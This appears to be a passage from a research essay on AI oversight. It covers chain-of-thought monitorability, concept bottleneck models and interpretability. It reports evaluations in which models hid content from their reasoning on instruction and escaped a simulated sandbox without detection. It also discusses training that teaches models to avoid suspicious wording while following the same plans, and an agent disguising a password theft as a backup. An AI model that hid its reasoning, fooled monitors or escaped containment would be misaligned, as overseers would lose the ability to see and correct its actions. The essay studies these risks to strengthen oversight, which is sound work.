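One of these properties is a model's need to write its reasoning down. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that without any written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. Puduppully and colleagues' small model could already solve short arithmetic problems while writing irrelevant text. As the limit rises, models can solve harder problems without a written trace, so an overseer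 has less reason to assume that the answer depends on it.

AISI also instructed models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The test shows that models can do this when explicitly told to, but AISI gives no estimate of how often they hide content in normal use.

Another test measured whether models could break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can access. With the weakest protection, 45% of the escape attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor saw only actions, so the result is evidence about the limits of action monitoring, not the legibility of the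 model's reasoning. Those limits make readable reasoning more valuable, since *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors with access to the reasoning do better than monitors that see only actions.

### What developers say about their training

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls readable reasoning an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy, but the company's own research suggests that reasoning will be hard to keep readable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that make monitoring harder: solving problems without written reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. Models that predicted text better after pretraining were also better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some architecture changes improved this ability too. Reinforcement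 learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over their written reasoning.

This is better causal evidence than comparing finished models, because the researchers studied separate parts of the training process. But both abilities are indirect measures, and OpenAI calls them imperfect. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write down its real reasoning.

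In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) asked developers to consider how their training decisions affect monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, who co-authored the 2025 paper, has warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Constantin also reports that, under the European Union's code of practice, developers file the evaluations the 2025 paper requested with the EU's AI Office.

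Such a filing would be most informative if the developer disclosed whether and how it had rewarded the content of the reasoning. A trace free of suspicious plans is weaker evidence of good behaviour if training penalised suspicious text, because the model may have learned to avoid suspicious wording while still following the same plans.

### People working with concept models

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether concept bottlenecks help people make better decisions. They ran two online experiments. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart, using concepts such as "striped chest". Each model had six concepts, to keep the task manageable.

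The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups: one had no help, one saw only the model's label, one saw the label and the detected concepts, and one could also edit the concepts and watch the prediction update. Everyone classified ten items, chosen so that the model was correct on eight, without being told whether their answers were right. The table gives people's accuracy in per cent.

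| Support | Emails | Sparrows | Sparrows that the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 | 74 |
| Label | 81 | 79 | 85 |
| Label and concepts | 83 | 82 | 90 |
| Label and editable concepts | 83 | 83 | 89 |

Concepts did not bring a statistically significant gain in overall accuracy over the label alone in either experiment. But when the model was wrong about an email, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. The evidence for this difference is not strong (p = 0.047).

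The sparrow experiment is less encouraging about whether people notice the model's errors. When the model was wrong, people who could edit its concepts classified 60% of the images correctly. The reported averages imply about 69% for people without help and about 50% for those who saw concepts they couldn't edit, though rounding could shift these estimates by up to five points. The pool contained only four images that the model got wrong, and the researchers found no significant differences between the groups on them. Most of the benefit of showing concepts therefore came from making people more likely to accept the model's correct answers.

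In the sparrow experiment, people were more likely to edit a concept when the model had it wrong. They changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. But they left two thirds of the wrong concepts unchanged, even though the researchers had picked photographs in which every concept was clearly visible. About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did.

Without those people, accuracy with editable sparrow concepts rose to 86%, significantly above the label-only group. But leaving them out undoes the random assignment, so the gain may reflect greater effort by people who edit concepts. Bogani and colleagues doubt that effort explains the whole gain, since the same exclusion made no difference for emails. However, effort may matter more for inspecting an unfamiliar bird than for reading an email.

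People who edited concepts were also less inclined than the label-only group to agree that the system could outperform a novice. This is not necessarily a drawback in an overseer, since these people had looked more closely at a model that was wrong on a fifth of the items.

The sparrows were presumably unfamiliar to most participants but not to the model, which had trained on photographs from the same dataset. After a distribution shift, the subject may instead be familiar to the expert but not to the model. Bogani and colleagues describe a small experiment by Furby and colleagues (2025) that comes closer to this situation. People played blackjack with help from a concept model, and being able to edit its concepts seemed to help most when the model was less accurate. Each group had only 13 people, so this is weak evidence that editing becomes more valuable as a model starts to fail.

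### Fewer failures, or failures that people can catch

A legible model could benefit oversight by failing less often, or by failing in ways that people can foresee, notice or correct. The second benefit doesn't require the first. Suppose a model has error rate e, a person corrects a fraction d of its errors, and the same person wrongly overrides a fraction r of its correct answers. For a choice between two labels, the final error rate is

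e(1 − d) + (1 − e)r

In the sparrow experiment with editable concepts, the model was wrong 20% of the time (e), people caught 60% of its errors (d), and they overrode 11% of its correct answers (r). The missed errors contributed 8 points to the final error rate and the overridden correct answers contributed 8.8, for a total of about 17%. When people saw only the label, they caught about 55% of the errors and overrode 15% of the correct answers, which gives a final error rate of 21%. The concepts helped somewhat more by reducing false corrections than by exposing errors.

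A less accurate model can therefore lead to better decisions. Suppose the bottleneck raised the model's own error rate to 24%. With the same d and r as before, the final error rate would be 18%, below the 21% for the more accurate model that showed only its label.

But a distribution shift can change d and r as well as e. If misleading concepts led people to accept more wrong answers and d fell to 30%, the final error rate in this example would rise to 25%, and people would do better with the label-only model. Accuracy on shifted data measures e, but an overseer also needs to know d and r under the same shift. Kirchner and colleagues' study of contractors gives some evidence that people judge more legible solutions more accurately, but the problems in it were of familiar kinds.

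### Predicting failures in advance

An overseer who can predict where a model will fail can avoid using it in those cases. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that knowing how a model works internally could let overseers predict failures before anyone has examples of them.

They imagine a system that translates English into Spanish, where "doctor" needs a grammatical gender. In the training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A researcher finds a neuron that makes the translation masculine. The training data cannot show whether the neuron responds to "doctor" or to "man", but a new sentence about a female doctor can. If the neuron responds to "doctor", the system will use the masculine form for her. If it responds to "man", the system has no such bias. Such an interpretation is useful because the researcher can write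 a test sentence that could prove it wrong.

Lee and colleagues set three standards for interpretations. An interpretation must be refutable by a test, hold up when someone repeats the analysis on other inputs, and predict new behaviour. They judge that no current family of methods meets all three, and they rate concept bottlenecks as testable, possibly reproducible and not predictive.

The last rating is probably right about the concept detectors but too harsh about the final layer. In the knee example from Koh and colleagues, a doctor who sees a large weight on "swelling" can predict that the model will underestimate arthritis in patients who take anti-inflammatory drugs. But nobody can tell from the word "swelling" whether the detector will work on images from a different x-ray machine. Schmalwasser and colleagues predicted that kind of failure by measuring how different the new images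 were, which doesn't require reading any concepts.

Lee and colleagues' argument is a proposal, and they describe cases that count against it. In one, researchers studied a model on chat conversations and found an internal feature for refusing harmful requests, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text. An interpretation can therefore fail under a distribution shift, when an overseer needs it.

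Developers could test whether seeing a model's concepts helps people predict its failures. One group would read the model's concepts and weights and predict which out-of-distribution inputs it will get wrong. Another group would make the same predictions from a sample of the model's past errors, without seeing the concepts. If the first group did no better, the concepts would not have helped, however sensible they looked.

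### A strict bottleneck or a side channel

The choice between a strict bottleneck and a side channel depends mainly on whether the concept list is complete. When experts have a short checklist, as for knee x-rays, a strict bottleneck loses little, and people can still correct its concepts on degraded images. Everyday photographs have no such checklist, so a side channel keeps evidence that the model needs, but the model may also use it to learn a shortcut that correcting the concepts won't fix.

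The number of concepts matters for human overseers too. Bogani and colleagues limited their models to six concepts, and many participants still ignored the concepts. An overseer can't be expected to check 112 attributes for every bird, so a realistic test should let people correct only as many concepts as they would have time for at work.

Before anyone relies on a strict bottleneck, experts should label the concepts in a sample of shifted inputs. The developer can run the model on that sample twice, once with its own concepts and once with the experts' labels. Suppose accuracy has fallen from 80% to 55% but returns to 78% with the experts' labels. The model is detecting concepts badly, and human correction can help. If accuracy reaches only 57%, the rule that connects concepts to predictions has probably broken down or the concept list is missing something important, and correcting the concepts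 will still leave many wrong answers.

A model with a side channel also needs a check on how much its decisions rely on that unnamed residual. Guide Labs used held-out text to measure how much of Steerling's output comes from concepts. If the residual's share grew sharply on unfamiliar text, an overseer who read only the concepts would miss more of the decision when it was most likely to be wrong. Developers should therefore report the residual's share separately for shifted inputs and for the model's errors on them.

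### Readable working or a readable translation

When a person can judge an answer on its own merits, as with a mathematical proof, it may be enough to translate the model's answer into a legible form after the model has produced it. This also avoids most of the legibility tax.

AI agents are a different case because much of the risk lies in what they intend to do next. An agent that copies a password file could later describe the action as a routine backup. If the agent writes out its reasoning before acting, a monitor may see the purpose and stop it. This advantage depends on the agent needing written reasoning to do the task, and GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that agents will need it for fewer tasks.

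People outside the leading AI companies already have to rely on something like a translation, because they see summaries of a model's reasoning. Bhambri and colleagues found that a summary can be easier to read than the original. But readers can't tell from a summary whether a doubtful step was left out.

When a model writes out its reasoning, developers should measure how many out-of-distribution problems it can solve without writing anything. On the remaining problems, they should replace intermediate results in the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes accordingly. Suppose a model writes that a rate is 0.2, and someone changes it to 0.5. If the model continues correctly from 0.5, its later steps depend on the text. If it still gives its original answer, a monitor is reading text that doesn't affect the answer. Developers should also check whether the steps are valid, because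 an answer can depend on steps that are wrong.

A developer needs to test translations on wrong answers, which would mean collecting out-of-distribution problems that the solver gets wrong, translating its solutions, and giving reviewers either the original or the translation. A good translator should make the errors easier to find. If reviewers accept more wrong answers after translation, the translator has made the solutions more persuasive without making them easier to check. The developer should also test the solver on a variation of each problem it solved, since the translation may not reflect the solver's method.

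### Rewarding the reasoning or leaving it alone

If developers don't reward or penalize the content of reasoning traces, they avoid the risk that a model learns to satisfy a grader while continuing to misbehave. But OpenAI's findings imply that the traces may become less informative even then.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a reward that uses neither a monitor nor human labels. It favours traces that are informative about the model's own output. In information theory, the quantity is

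information = H(output) − H(output | trace)

where H is the uncertainty about what the model will do, given the prompt. Suppose a model is equally likely to refuse or to comply with a request, which is one bit of uncertainty. If a reader of the trace can predict the outcome with 90% accuracy, 0.47 bits remain and the trace has supplied 0.53.

The researchers tried this reward on three models whose earlier training had made their reasoning harder to monitor. One had learned to compress its reasoning, another had learned to obscure its reasoning while training against a monitor, and they had fine-tuned the third on synthetic documents. All three became easier to monitor. In models without such damage, the reward helped monitors predict unsafe responses.

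These results suggest that developers can reward informative reasoning without rewarding text that merely looks innocent. But the reward doesn't guarantee an explanation, because a trace that read "I will comply" would predict the output perfectly without giving any reason for it. A private code could do the same for a reader who knew it. Nor does the reward give a direct reason to expect better answers after a distribution shift, since a trace can be fully informative about a wrong answer.

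The decisive test is whether the improvement carries over to tasks and kinds of misbehaviour that were absent from the training. Developers should compare a monitor that sees the trace with one that sees only actions, to measure what the trace adds. Where they can, they should use the model's own failures, because Roytburg and colleagues' monitors did much better on errors planted in GPT-OSS-120B's traces than on errors the model made itself. They should also run the same tests on a copy trained without the reward, because that is the only way to find out how much the reward reduced accuracy.

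The number of tests limits what an overseer can conclude about a monitor. If a monitor catches every failure in 300 independent trials, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). For an agent that fails 10,000 times a year, that rate would mean about 100 missed failures a year. The estimate holds only for tasks like those in the trials.
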